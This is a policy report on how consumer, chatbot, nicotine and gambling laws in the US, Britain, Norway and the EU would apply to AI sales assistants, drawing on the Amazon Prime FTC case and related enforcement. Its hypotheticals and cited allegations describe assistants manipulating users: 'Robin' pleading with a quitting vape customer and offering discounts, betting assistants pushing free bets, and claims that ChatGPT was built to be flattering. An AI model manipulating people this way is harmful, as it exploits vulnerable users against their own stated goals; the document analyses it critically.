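Clicking on a benefit or an offer took the customer out of the cancellation process with the subscription still running. Amazon's researchers found that some people left partway through because they thought they had finished. According to internal documents leaked to Insider and described in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, cancellations dropped by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad.

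### What Amazon's staff knew

Amazon employees repeatedly tried to fix the Prime sign-up pages. In 2018, a team tested clearer wording, including a plain "No Thanks", and found that it reduced subscriptions. At a meeting that September, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The managers of Prime, whose performance Amazon judged largely by subscriber numbers, opposed the changes. In June 2019, Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president, told staff to improve the pages, but only "while not hurting signups".

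In September 2020, Amazon introduced clearer pages that showed the price outside the small print and had a proper button for declining. Subscriptions fell again, and by December executives had decided to return to the old design. The FTC says this happened after every attempt to make the pages clearer. A/B tests could make a betting assistant pushier in a similar way. At Amazon, though, staff could see what was wrong with the version that sold more subscriptions. In late 2020, designers and researchers wrote in a draft memo that the company used techniques "designed to mislead or trick users".

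The FTC had difficulty getting this evidence. It demanded documents in March 2021, and a year later Amazon had produced fewer than 9,000, having searched the files of eight of the roughly 500 employees who might have had relevant material. Then Business Insider published leaked material, and the FTC realised how much it hadn't received. The FTC also accuses executives of marking ordinary business emails as legally privileged, which would have kept them from investigators.

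### The ruling and the settlement

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 and added three executives as defendants that September. On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before disclosing all of Prime's terms. Courthouse News quotes his view that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" on that point. He left it to a jury to decide whether Iliad, Prime's cancellation process, was simple, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules*. The trial began on 22 September (Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025)), and the parties settled three days later. The jury therefore never reached a verdict on Iliad, and the case doesn't establish how many clicks a company can require to cancel.

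Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that 35 million customers were affected, which works out at about $43 each. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) also requires Amazon to:

- provide a clear way to decline Prime, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping"
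- mention Prime on the button that starts a subscription
- show the price and the automatic renewal on the sign-up page
- let customers cancel through the medium they used to sign up, by a method that isn't difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming

Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from a few findings in the order. Smith (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, quotes Amazon's statement that the company and its executives have "always followed the law".

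The settlement is large, but it equals only about five weeks of Prime subscription fees, and the refunds cover six years. The designs may still have been profitable, but the public can't tell because the complaint's figures for accidental sign-ups and failed cancellations are blacked out.

### Three other cases

The FTC also used its unfairness power against Epic Games, maker of the video game *Fortnite*. Epic agreed in December 2022 to refund $245 million. The FTC alleged that the game's confusing buttons let players buy items by accident, for instance while waking the game from sleep mode, and that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The case fitted the unfairness test well because players couldn't reasonably avoid charges they didn't know they were incurring.

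In 2025, the FTC sued Uber under ROSCA over its subscription service. BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* cites the case as a sign of continued enforcement. The FTC alleged that cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber denied making cancellation difficult and said that most people could cancel in 20 seconds or less. Both sets of figures could be accurate if Uber treated customers differently depending on when and how they tried to cancel.

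In gambling, Connecticut investigated DraftKings over offers that promised to match customers' deposits or add a bonus to them. The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *DraftKings Agrees to Voluntarily Return $3 Million to Connecticut Consumers* (2025) announced in July that the company would return more than $3 million to 7,000 people, roughly $430 each. Many had been unaware of the terms, such as having to bet a certain amount before they got the bonus. DraftKings also agreed to train its marketing staff in the state's laws. Because the settlement was about unclear terms, it offers little help to a customer who understood an offer but couldn't resist it.

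### The rule that mentioned chatbots

The FTC had tried to define simple cancellation in its "click to cancel" rule, finalised in October 2024, which would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. Sellers could not have made online customers talk to a chatbot to cancel unless those customers had also talked to one when they signed up. An earlier draft would also have restricted appeals to customers who were leaving, by requiring sellers to ask whether they wanted to hear an offer before making it, but the FTC dropped that requirement from the final version.

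A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, just before it would have taken effect. The FTC had not done a preliminary analysis that the law requires (Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*). In February 2026, the FTC formally restored its 1973 rule, which covers product-of-the-month plans (Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026)).

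The FTC restarted work on the click-to-cancel rule on 11 March 2026 by asking for public comments. According to Regulatory Oversight, it provided no draft text and asked whether a new rule was necessary. BCLP expects the process to take years. ROSCA still applies in the meantime, and Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) points out that the FTC never stopped enforcing the rule's main principles through the older laws.

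Britain has put similar ideas into law in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Its subscription rules require sellers to send reminders before renewals, give customers cooling-off periods, and let them leave without taking any step that isn't reasonably necessary. The government has postponed the start of these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest. A seller would struggle to argue that answering an emotional plea is a necessary step. But if an agent cancelled the contract first and said it was sorry afterwards, the customer would not have had to take an extra step.

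### "Cancel my plan"

Suppose an American woman pays $40 a month for vape cartridges through an app with an assistant named Robin. She signed up in two taps. When she types "cancel my plan" and adds that she is trying to quit, Robin replies that it would really miss her after all these months and offers her the next box at half price. She closes the app without answering, and two weeks later the company charges her $40.

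The table shows how American law would probably treat this conversation and some variations on it.

| What happens | Legal claim | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Chat is the only way to cancel, and the company charges her after she asks | ROSCA: simple cancellation | Good |
| The app also has an obvious "cancel" button | ROSCA: simple cancellation | Doubtful |
| She accepts the offer, and Robin doesn't mention that the full price returns after a month | ROSCA: terms and consent; deception | Good |
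| Robin falsely says that she can't cancel until next month | Deception | Good |
| Robin says it would miss her | Deception | Doubtful |
| Robin presses her to stay after she says she is trying to quit | Unfairness | Doubtful |

In the first case, the company might reply that she abandoned the process before finishing it. Many of Amazon's customers did the same, and under the settlement, people who started cancelling online but didn't finish were eligible for refunds. She also said plainly that she wanted to cancel, unlike someone who gets lost on a web page.

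If the app has a cancel button, or Robin cancels as soon as the customer repeats the request, the company has a much better defence. ROSCA doesn't forbid sellers from making offers. The Amazon order defines a "Save Offer" as any attempt to retain a customer who is trying to cancel, including any "reason to retain an agreement", which probably covers Robin's plea. But the order uses the term to decide who can get a refund, and its section on cancellation doesn't ban such offers.

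Robin's claim about missing her would be hard to challenge for two reasons. She knows that Robin is software, so a court may decide that a reasonable customer wouldn't take the remark literally. The remark also has to matter to her decision, and in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues the plea not to leave was one of the weakest appeals. The case would be stronger if the company had aimed Robin at lonely customers, because the court would then consider how a reasonable lonely person would understand the remark. The curiosity hook, which worked best in those experiments, would be even harder to challenge, because an assistant that says it has one more thing to tell her, and then tells her, hasn't lied.

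An unfairness claim comes closest to addressing the worry about engineered compulsion. The company could say that she could easily have avoided any injury by typing "no". Her lawyers could answer that someone with a compulsion can't easily do that, and that the company knew about her difficulty because she had just told Robin. The injury would include the health effects of more vaping as well as the $40. The argument is plausible, but this woman understood the offer, whereas Epic's players had no idea they were about to buy something. A court would also have to weigh the discount as a benefit to customers who were glad to get it.

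An American bettor in the position of the man who had lost £60 would have fewer options. ROSCA wouldn't apply, because he has no subscription. If the free bet came with hidden conditions, he could make a complaint like the one in Connecticut. If the offer was clear and honest, he could only claim unfairness or make the kinds of argument that customers are already trying in private lawsuits against betting companies.

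### Proving what an assistant does

Amazon showed the same pages to huge numbers of people, so one screenshot was evidence of what they all saw. Judge Chun could decide the billing question by looking at images of the site. The FTC could count the clicks, and it had emails and test results to show that executives knew about the problem. That knowledge matters because, although a company can violate ROSCA without meaning to, the FTC can obtain civil penalties only if the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law.

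Robin may write a particular reply only once, and nobody but the customer sees it, so the company could call it a fluke. An investigator would need many conversations to answer that. If 300 out of 1,000 randomly chosen cancellation chats contained an emotional plea, the true rate would almost certainly be between 27% and 33%. In one way, these transcripts would be better evidence than Amazon's screens, because they would show what happened to each customer. But investigators can get them only if the company has kept them, and the Amazon investigation suggests that regulators can't count on getting everything they ask for.

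Without transcripts, the investigator could open test accounts and try to cancel. That would work for the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited, some of which often gave manipulative replies, but it is a poor way to find rarer behaviour. If Robin pleads in 2% of chats, 50 test conversations have a 36% chance of missing it. Robin might also plead only with long-standing customers, which new test accounts would not reveal.

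Counting clicks gets harder too. Suppose that each time a customer asks to cancel, there is a 50% chance that Robin does it. Customers would need to ask twice on average, matching a two-tap sign-up, but one in 16 would have to ask at least five times. A court would need to decide whether cancelling has to be "simple" for the average customer or for the unlucky ones, a question that doesn't come up when everyone sees the same pages.

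A system prompt instructing Robin to plead would be about as useful to the FTC as Amazon's memos. If Robin learned to plead in training instead, the customer could still have a good claim for a refund, but the penalty would be harder to justify. The company's performance figures might then help show that it knew about the pleading. Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented. A company that judged Robin the same way, and read some of the conversations, could hardly deny knowing how Robin prevented them.

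### Eight states against OpenAI

State attorneys general are already testing whether consumer law covers the way a chatbot behaves. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion, which they say encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, and that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice.

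OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The suits follow Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims over children's safety (Levy, 2026, in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The claim about safety is more conventional, because a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with what the company knew. The claim about agreeableness is closer to the case against Robin. If a court accepts that a company can break consumer law by giving a chatbot a manner that wins trust and keeps people talking, a regulator might not need to find a false statement in any reply. The states would still have to show that this manner caused harm. OpenAI's internal debate over HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT, would be an obvious source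 of evidence.

None of the eight cases had been resolved by early December 2026. They are about dangerous advice and harm to children, so even a clear win for the states might not settle whether an assistant may legally persuade an adult to place another bet. Because the states sued separately, their courts could rule differently.

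## Which laws already cover such an agent?

The states suing OpenAI are relying on consumer laws written before companion chatbots existed. Since 2025, some states have passed laws about these chatbots, and the European Union has banned certain kinds of manipulation by AI. Nicotine and gambling also have their own rules. But most of these laws offer little to an adult who is trying to bet or vape less. The strictest chatbot rules protect minors, who can't legally gamble or buy nicotine.

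### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over repeated interactions. An operator is anyone who offers a platform with such a chatbot to users in the state. A vape company could be an operator even if it rented the underlying model from someone else.

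Operators must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human
- have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- report their crisis referrals to the state each year, starting in July 2027

Operators must also give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break, and some protection from sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

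Robin, the vape company's assistant that said it would miss a customer, could well meet this definition. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, note that a chatbot can be covered even if it wasn't designed for companionship. The company's best defence would be the exemption for bots used "only" for customer service or a business's operational purposes. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that this wording is open to interpretation when a chatbot also does other things. A court could decide that selling cartridges is an operational purpose, but that would be harder to argue for months of friendly conversation.

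Bookmakers are less likely to test the definition, because California hasn't legalised online sports betting. New York has, and its companion law took effect in November 2025. New York State Legislature's *Section 1700. Definitions* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

1. remembering earlier interactions and preferences to personalise the conversation
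2. asking unprompted questions about emotions
3. keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user

Suppose the man who lost £60 lived in New York. His betting assistant remembers him and has talked to him for months, but it may never have asked how he feels. If it started asking "How are you holding up after last night?", the law would be more likely to apply. The bookmaker could probably avoid the law by removing such questions while keeping all its offers.

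New York also exempts systems used solely for customer service or to "strictly" provide information about a company's products. This would exempt an assistant that only answers questions about odds, but probably not one that sympathizes with a user about a referee's decision and then suggests a bet.

Even if the law covered the man's assistant, it would do little to stop the assistant from pushing bets. The assistant could still offer him a free bet when he says he ought to stop. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that he isn't talking to a human, which he already knows. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours. New York State Legislature's *Section 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) adds a duty to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis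 services, which could matter a great deal to a gambler in despair.

### The ban California dropped

An earlier version of SB 243 would have gone much further. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) quotes an objection to a clause that barred operators from giving any user rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The clause, which covered adults as well as children, also restricted attempts to encourage more use. A chatbot covered by the law would clearly have violated it by giving away a free bet in one chat out of ten.

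The final law does not include the ban. Amendments in the Assembly narrowed the bill considerably and removed independent audits. According to a separate analysis for the California Legislature, the bill lost some supporters because late amendments also cut back the notices and exempted some products.

Neither analysis explains why legislators dropped the ban, but the objections on record suggest a reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the ban restricted speech, so the state would have to show that it served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored. The group doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what all users, especially adults, could experience. Industry groups also opposed the bill. The free-speech argument seems stronger against a ban on unpredictable affection than against a ban on unpredictable free bets, which are financial inducements,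 but the clause did not distinguish between them.

### Rules against manipulation, mostly for minors

Oregon revived the idea, but only for users whom an operator knows or has reason to believe are minors. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the operator must take reasonable measures to stop its AI companion from delivering rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent with the companion.

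Oregon's law also applies when a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete an account. The companion must not respond with unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. Jessie's "Please don't leave, I need you!" would clearly break this rule. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" probably wouldn't, because it appeals to curiosity. The law therefore restricts one of the weakest appeals in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, but apparently not the strongest.

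Oregon defines a companion much as New York does and has a similar exemption for customer service. Washington's exemption is narrower. As quoted in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), it excludes a customer-service bot that both sustains a relationship over repeated interactions and is likely to produce emotional responses. Robin does both, so the company couldn't rely on calling it customer service. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

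Washington also restricts engagement techniques aimed at minors. The version of the bill that passed the House, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), lists excessive praise designed to prolong use, making users feel guilty for wanting to leave, and requests for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". It treats violations as unfair or deceptive acts under the state's consumer protection law.

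California passed a second chatbot law, Adam's Law, in September 2026. Its full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that allow children to take reasonable measures against many of the same techniques. Chatbots must not discourage children from taking breaks or suggest that they need to return often. This wording is broader than Oregon's and might cover the curiosity hook. By default, the law also:

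- turns off memory of past conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers
- turns off push notifications
- limits a single session to one hour
- limits total use of an operator's chatbots to two hours a day

Only a parent can change these settings. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

These are the closest American rules to a ban on engineered compulsion, but bookmakers can easily avoid them. Eichen and Leong explain that an operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Licensed bookmakers have to keep minors out anyway. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must give most of the child protections to everyone, but a bookmaker would have no reason to choose that option.

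The rules could matter more for vaping, since some minors already use smart vapes. Adam's Law bars chatbots from encouraging children to consume "narcotics or alcohol", but doesn't mention nicotine or gambling. Operators that allow children must also assess and reduce foreseeable risks of physical and financial harm, which could include harm from nicotine and gambling.

Adam's Law also appears to leave a six-month gap in protections for children in California. It repeals SB 243's special protections for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July.

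Other states may go further. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong, so a seller there couldn't avoid that duty by arguing that its assistant isn't a companion. New York State Senate bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) would ban emotional appeals and flattery aimed at minors. It would exempt a customer-service chatbot only if the chatbot couldn't discuss anything else, so an assistant that chats about football wouldn't qualify.

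California has also started to regulate addictive design outside chatbots. One law requires social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16, or bar those users (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported Adam's Law, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged the governor to veto the social media law.

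### What the federal government has done

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, particularly to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the answers could help it bring cases later.

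None of the seven companies mainly sells nicotine or bets. The inquiry could still be a useful precedent, because the FTC could ask a bookmaker the same question about how its assistant makes money from conversations.

The federal government is also trying to limit what states can do. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on free-speech grounds, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. But a court that accepted the Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument about unpredictable rewards might also doubt parts of Oregon's law, though the limit to minors would give Oregon a stronger defence.

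### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act protects adults too. Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright. The ban on manipulation has several elements, all of which must be present:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
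3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

Suppose the man with the betting app lived in Ireland. If the assistant picked the Spanish match because of his losses and hid that reason behind friendly talk about football, one could argue that the first element was met. The bookmaker would reply that the man knew he was being offered a bet. The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

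An assistant that learned to push bets in training could still be covered, despite the word "purposefully". The second element can be met by the effect alone. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission also accepts that a system can use manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for instance because it learned them from training data or feedback. A company that took proper steps to prevent this would have a better defence. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

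The third element is hard to prove for an individual customer, who might have bet anyway. A bookmaker's A/B tests could show that an assistant caused many extra bets, but not which customers placed those extra bets.

"Significant harm" includes physical, psychological and financial harm under the guidelines. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also add up, so a year of nightly prompts to bet that led to heavy debt might qualify, even though a single £5 bet hardly would. A vape company's assistant that repeatedly talked people out of quitting could also cause significant harm, although that harm might take decades to appear.

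A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. A system that targeted people in severe financial difficulty could fall under it. Compulsive gambling is not on the list, so lawyers would have to argue that a serious gambling disorder counts as a disability, or rely on the debts it had caused.

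The guidelines give an example that comes close to engineered compulsion: a game that uses AI to learn how individual children behave and then gives them personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. An adult gambler would have a harder case against a bookmaker that used the same technique. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

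The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the gap. The Commission intends it to address dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, including practices that don't cause enough harm to fall under Article 5. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before the Act could become law.

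### Does nicotine law reach the software?

In the United States, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new nicotine product. The product must be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", which the FDA judges across the whole population. The FDA considers whether the product would make existing users more or less likely to quit, and whether it would lead other people to start.

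This test suits an embedded agent well. Company records showing that Robin talked customers out of quitting would be evidence against authorisation. Unlike a consumer lawsuit, the authorisation process puts the burden of proof on the company before the product goes on sale.

Under the FDA's regulations, software counts as a component or part of a tobacco product if it is intended or reasonably expected to affect the product's performance or to be used with it. An assistant that raised the nicotine dose or unlocked the device would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether a chatbot in a separate shopping app would, because the customer could use the vape without it. A company could get a simple device authorised and add a chatbot in a later update. Changing a component makes a product legally "new", so the company might need another authorisation, but the FDA would first have to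 find out about the update.

Many sellers ignore the requirement, which is the larger problem. By July 2025, the FDA had authorised only 39 e-cigarette products, while the researcher tracking smart vapes counted thousands of devices. A company that never applied for authorisation wouldn't have submitted its chatbot for review either. The FDA can act against such products without proving anything about the chatbot, but there are already far more of these products than it can easily remove.

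### What gambling regulators require

British rules come closest to protecting the man who said he ought to stop. The Gambling Commission requires licensed online operators to look for signs of harm and act on them. The indicators they must use include spending, time spent gambling, and contact initiated by the customer. If he tells an operator's agent that he can't stop, the operator would struggle to argue that the message doesn't count as customer contact because software received it.

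When a customer shows strong indicators of harm, the company must stop marketing to him and prevent him from taking up new bonus offers. An assistant that then offered him a free bet would break this rule. But each company defines "strong indicators" in its own procedures, so a £60 loss and one remark about stopping might not be enough. The rule also wouldn't necessarily prevent the assistant from arguing with him about a penalty until the next match began.

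States license bookmakers in the United States, which has no equivalent federal duty. Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko introduced the SAFE Bet Act in Congress to set national minimum standards. It would prohibit bookmakers from using AI to track individual customers' gambling, create offers for specific people or develop products such as bets on the next play. Congress has not passed the bill. Legislators in some states have introduced bills with similar aims.

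The ban on individual offers would apply to much of what makes a betting assistant worrying, and it would be easier to enforce than Article 5 because nobody would have to prove manipulation or harm. It would also cover an uplift model used to send ordinary emails. The bill would still let an assistant use a friendly persona to promote a bonus that everyone gets. The ban on tracking might stop companies from using AI to find customers in trouble, unless legislators wrote a clear exception.

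### What model providers forbid

A bookmaker that builds its assistant on another company's model has to accept that company's terms. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for real-money gambling, which is a stricter rule for a betting assistant than anything in the state chatbot laws. However, the rule is only contractual. OpenAI can cut off a customer that breaks it, but the policies don't allow a gambler who loses money to fine the bookmaker or demand its records. The policies contain no similar ban on selling nicotine to adults.

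OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is less specific. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists human agency and care among its five values, and both should discourage a model from talking someone out of quitting. But the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value. If the vape company uses the system prompt to ask for more sales and the customer asks for help quitting, the model has to weigh the two requests. The Model Spec also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as OpenAI wants.

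A seller can avoid a provider's supervision by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own servers. The licence may still forbid certain uses, but the provider won't see the conversations. The experiments with Llama show that the seller could then train the model on its own sales data.

The table shows how the main rules would apply to an assistant that pushes consumption.

| Rules | Vape assistant | Betting assistant | Subscription assistant |
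|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York companion laws | May cover a persona like Robin, but don't limit sales pitches | New York may cover a personal, emotional assistant, but doesn't limit offers | Cover most companion apps, but don't limit pleas to adults |
| State rules on manipulating minors, mostly from 2027 | Could protect underage users | Little effect, because bookmakers must exclude minors | Protect minors, mainly in companion apps |
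| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Possible, if manipulation is likely to cause serious health harm | Possible, if manipulation is likely to cause heavy losses | Unlikely for an unwanted monthly fee alone |
| Product rules | US authorisation may reach the software, but many sellers ignore it | Britain restricts offers after strong signs of harm; the US has no federal equivalent | ROSCA requires clear terms, consent and simple cancellation, but allows offers |
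| OpenAI's 2025 usage policies | No specific ban on sales to adults | Ban on real-money gambling | No specific ban |

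## Which limits on design and sale would reduce harm?

Nobody has yet measured what happens when a regulator restricts an embedded agent, but Britain and Norway have restricted gambling products and tracked the results. Those results give some idea of how much such rules can achieve and how companies get round them.

### Britain's slot rules

In October 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission introduced new rules for online slots. A spin must last at least 2.5 seconds. Companies can't offer autoplay, which keeps the reels spinning without the player pressing anything, or "slam stops", which cut a spin short. They must show players their net winnings or losses and the time they have spent playing, and they can't celebrate a payout that is no larger than the stake.

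The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compares the six months before the rules with the six months after. The share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, and the share of accounts losing more than £1,000 a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%. Because people played more sessions overall, however, the number of sessions longer than an hour rose by about 6%. The Commission found strong evidence that players had not raised their stakes to make up for slower games. But players were no better at stopping when they had planned to, and the Commission couldn't tell whether problem gambling had changed.

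These effects are small, and the change of season could account for some of them, since there was no comparison group. They may be small partly because the speed limit affects few people. Someone who spins every three to six seconds was already within it, and the Commission acknowledges that many people played more slowly than the new minimum. Wiggin, a law firm, describes later rules that set a five-second minimum for online games other than slots and extend the autoplay ban to all online gambling.

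The ban on celebrating losses has worked badly. Myles, Bennett and Newall (2026), in *Cue the sad trombone*, tested it by placing 1,904 bets on 26 popular slots. In 17 of the games, a payout smaller than the stake set off a sound that the game also used for wins. The researchers then played 400 British slot players 19 sounds that slots make after such payouts. On average, the players heard 15 of them as good news.

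The official guidance is part of the problem because it defines celebrating as using effects "associated with a win", so a company can comply by playing a different cheerful tune after a loss. Myles and colleagues suggest banning all sound after these payouts, but warn that silence alone may not remove the illusion of winning.

In spring 2025, Britain also capped stakes on online slots at £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25. According to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026), the largest operators kept £773 million from slots after paying winnings in January to March 2026, up 12% on the same months of 2025, before the caps. Active accounts rose by 6%, so revenue per account was about 6% higher. The share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%, but some operators had changed how they measure sessions.

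These totals don't show who lost the money, so the caps may still have protected the heaviest losers. But the caps still allow a lot of harm. Someone who stakes £5 every 2.5 seconds on a game with a 10% house edge loses an average of £720 an hour. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings from an independent evaluation by the end of 2026.

### What Norway removed and what it capped

Norway went much further. In 2001, it had about 19,000 slot machines in places such as shopping centres and bus stations. The government stopped them from taking banknotes in July 2006 and removed them a year later. Using surveys of about 28,000 people, Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021) estimated in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* that the share who had played the machines in the past year fell from 18.7% in 2005–2007 to 1.5% in 2008–2013, even though some replacements had arrived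 by then. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008.

The replacement machines, introduced mainly from 2009, were about a fifth as numerous as the ones they replaced. Players needed a personal card to use them and could lose only a limited amount. Rossow (2014) reports that helpline calls and gambling problems among adults then rose again, though not to their earlier levels. This strengthens the case for the ban, because a general decline in gambling can't easily explain a partial rebound. But the surveys had low response rates, and gambling was also becoming less common in Sweden and Denmark.

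Norway also limits how much people can lose online. In 2020, Norsk Tipping customers could lose no more than 20,000 kroner a month in total (about $2,000), and no more than 10,000 kroner on online casino games, bingo and scratch cards (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021, *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*).

A loss limit would cap a customer's losses however persuasive a betting assistant became, and no one would have to read the assistant's messages to enforce it. The limit would have to apply across companies. Norsk Tipping has a monopoly in Norway, but a British or American customer who reached the limit with one bookmaker could open an account with another.

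The number of problem gamblers in Norway fell from about 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in a later survey, according to Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says*, which notes that Norsk Tipping lowered its loss limits in between. That may have helped, but Norway also restricted payments to foreign gambling companies and, according to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*, banned their advertising in 2021. Loss limits weren't enough on their own, because the share of Norwegians with moderate or severe gambling problems rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2019 while limits were already in force.

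Critics can object that a loss limit is paternalistic because it stops a rich customer who enjoys roulette from spending money she can easily afford to lose. The British government accepted part of this argument. Its *A maximum stake limit for online slots games in Great Britain* defends the £5 cap partly on the grounds that it would disrupt most gamblers less. A regulator could also let customers raise their limits after showing that they can afford it, though this would require financial records that many people don't want to share.

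The objection is much weaker against most limits on embedded agents. A law that stops an assistant from offering another bet to the man who is £60 down prevents only the attempt to persuade him, and he can still place the bet.

### Reminders, breaks and blocks

Customers can often remove voluntary limits, and those who most need them may be the most likely to do so. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, studied Monzo bank customers who had blocked gambling payments. Their average gambling spend had risen from £6.90 a day to £22.90 a day in the week before they turned the block on. Among those who gambled more than average, a third later lifted the block for over 30 days, compared with a quarter of the rest. An assistant could also talk a customer into lifting a voluntary block, but not Norway's mandatory loss limit.

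Reminders to take a break are weaker still. In research by Auer and Griffiths, pop-ups ended only about 1% of long slot sessions, and the three-hourly notices in New York's companion law are less frequent and don't mention money. Companies can instead enforce breaks by blocking play, but the breaks have to be fairly long. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study in which a 90-second break after an hour's play on Norwegian gambling terminals did not reduce gambling.

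Hopfgartner and colleagues compared enforced breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes and 15 minutes in a randomised trial. Over five weeks, 21,129 of Norsk Tipping's online customers had at least one break after an hour of continuous play. Those who got 15 minutes stayed away disproportionately longer after they were free to play again, but when they returned, they bet as much as the others did. Telling players how much they had won or lost that day made no difference.

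In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) found that most of the benefit of the long breaks faded once everyone went back to 90-second breaks. The benefit that remained was mainly among people who had experienced many of the long breaks. An enforced break therefore seems to interrupt gambling without teaching people to gamble less.

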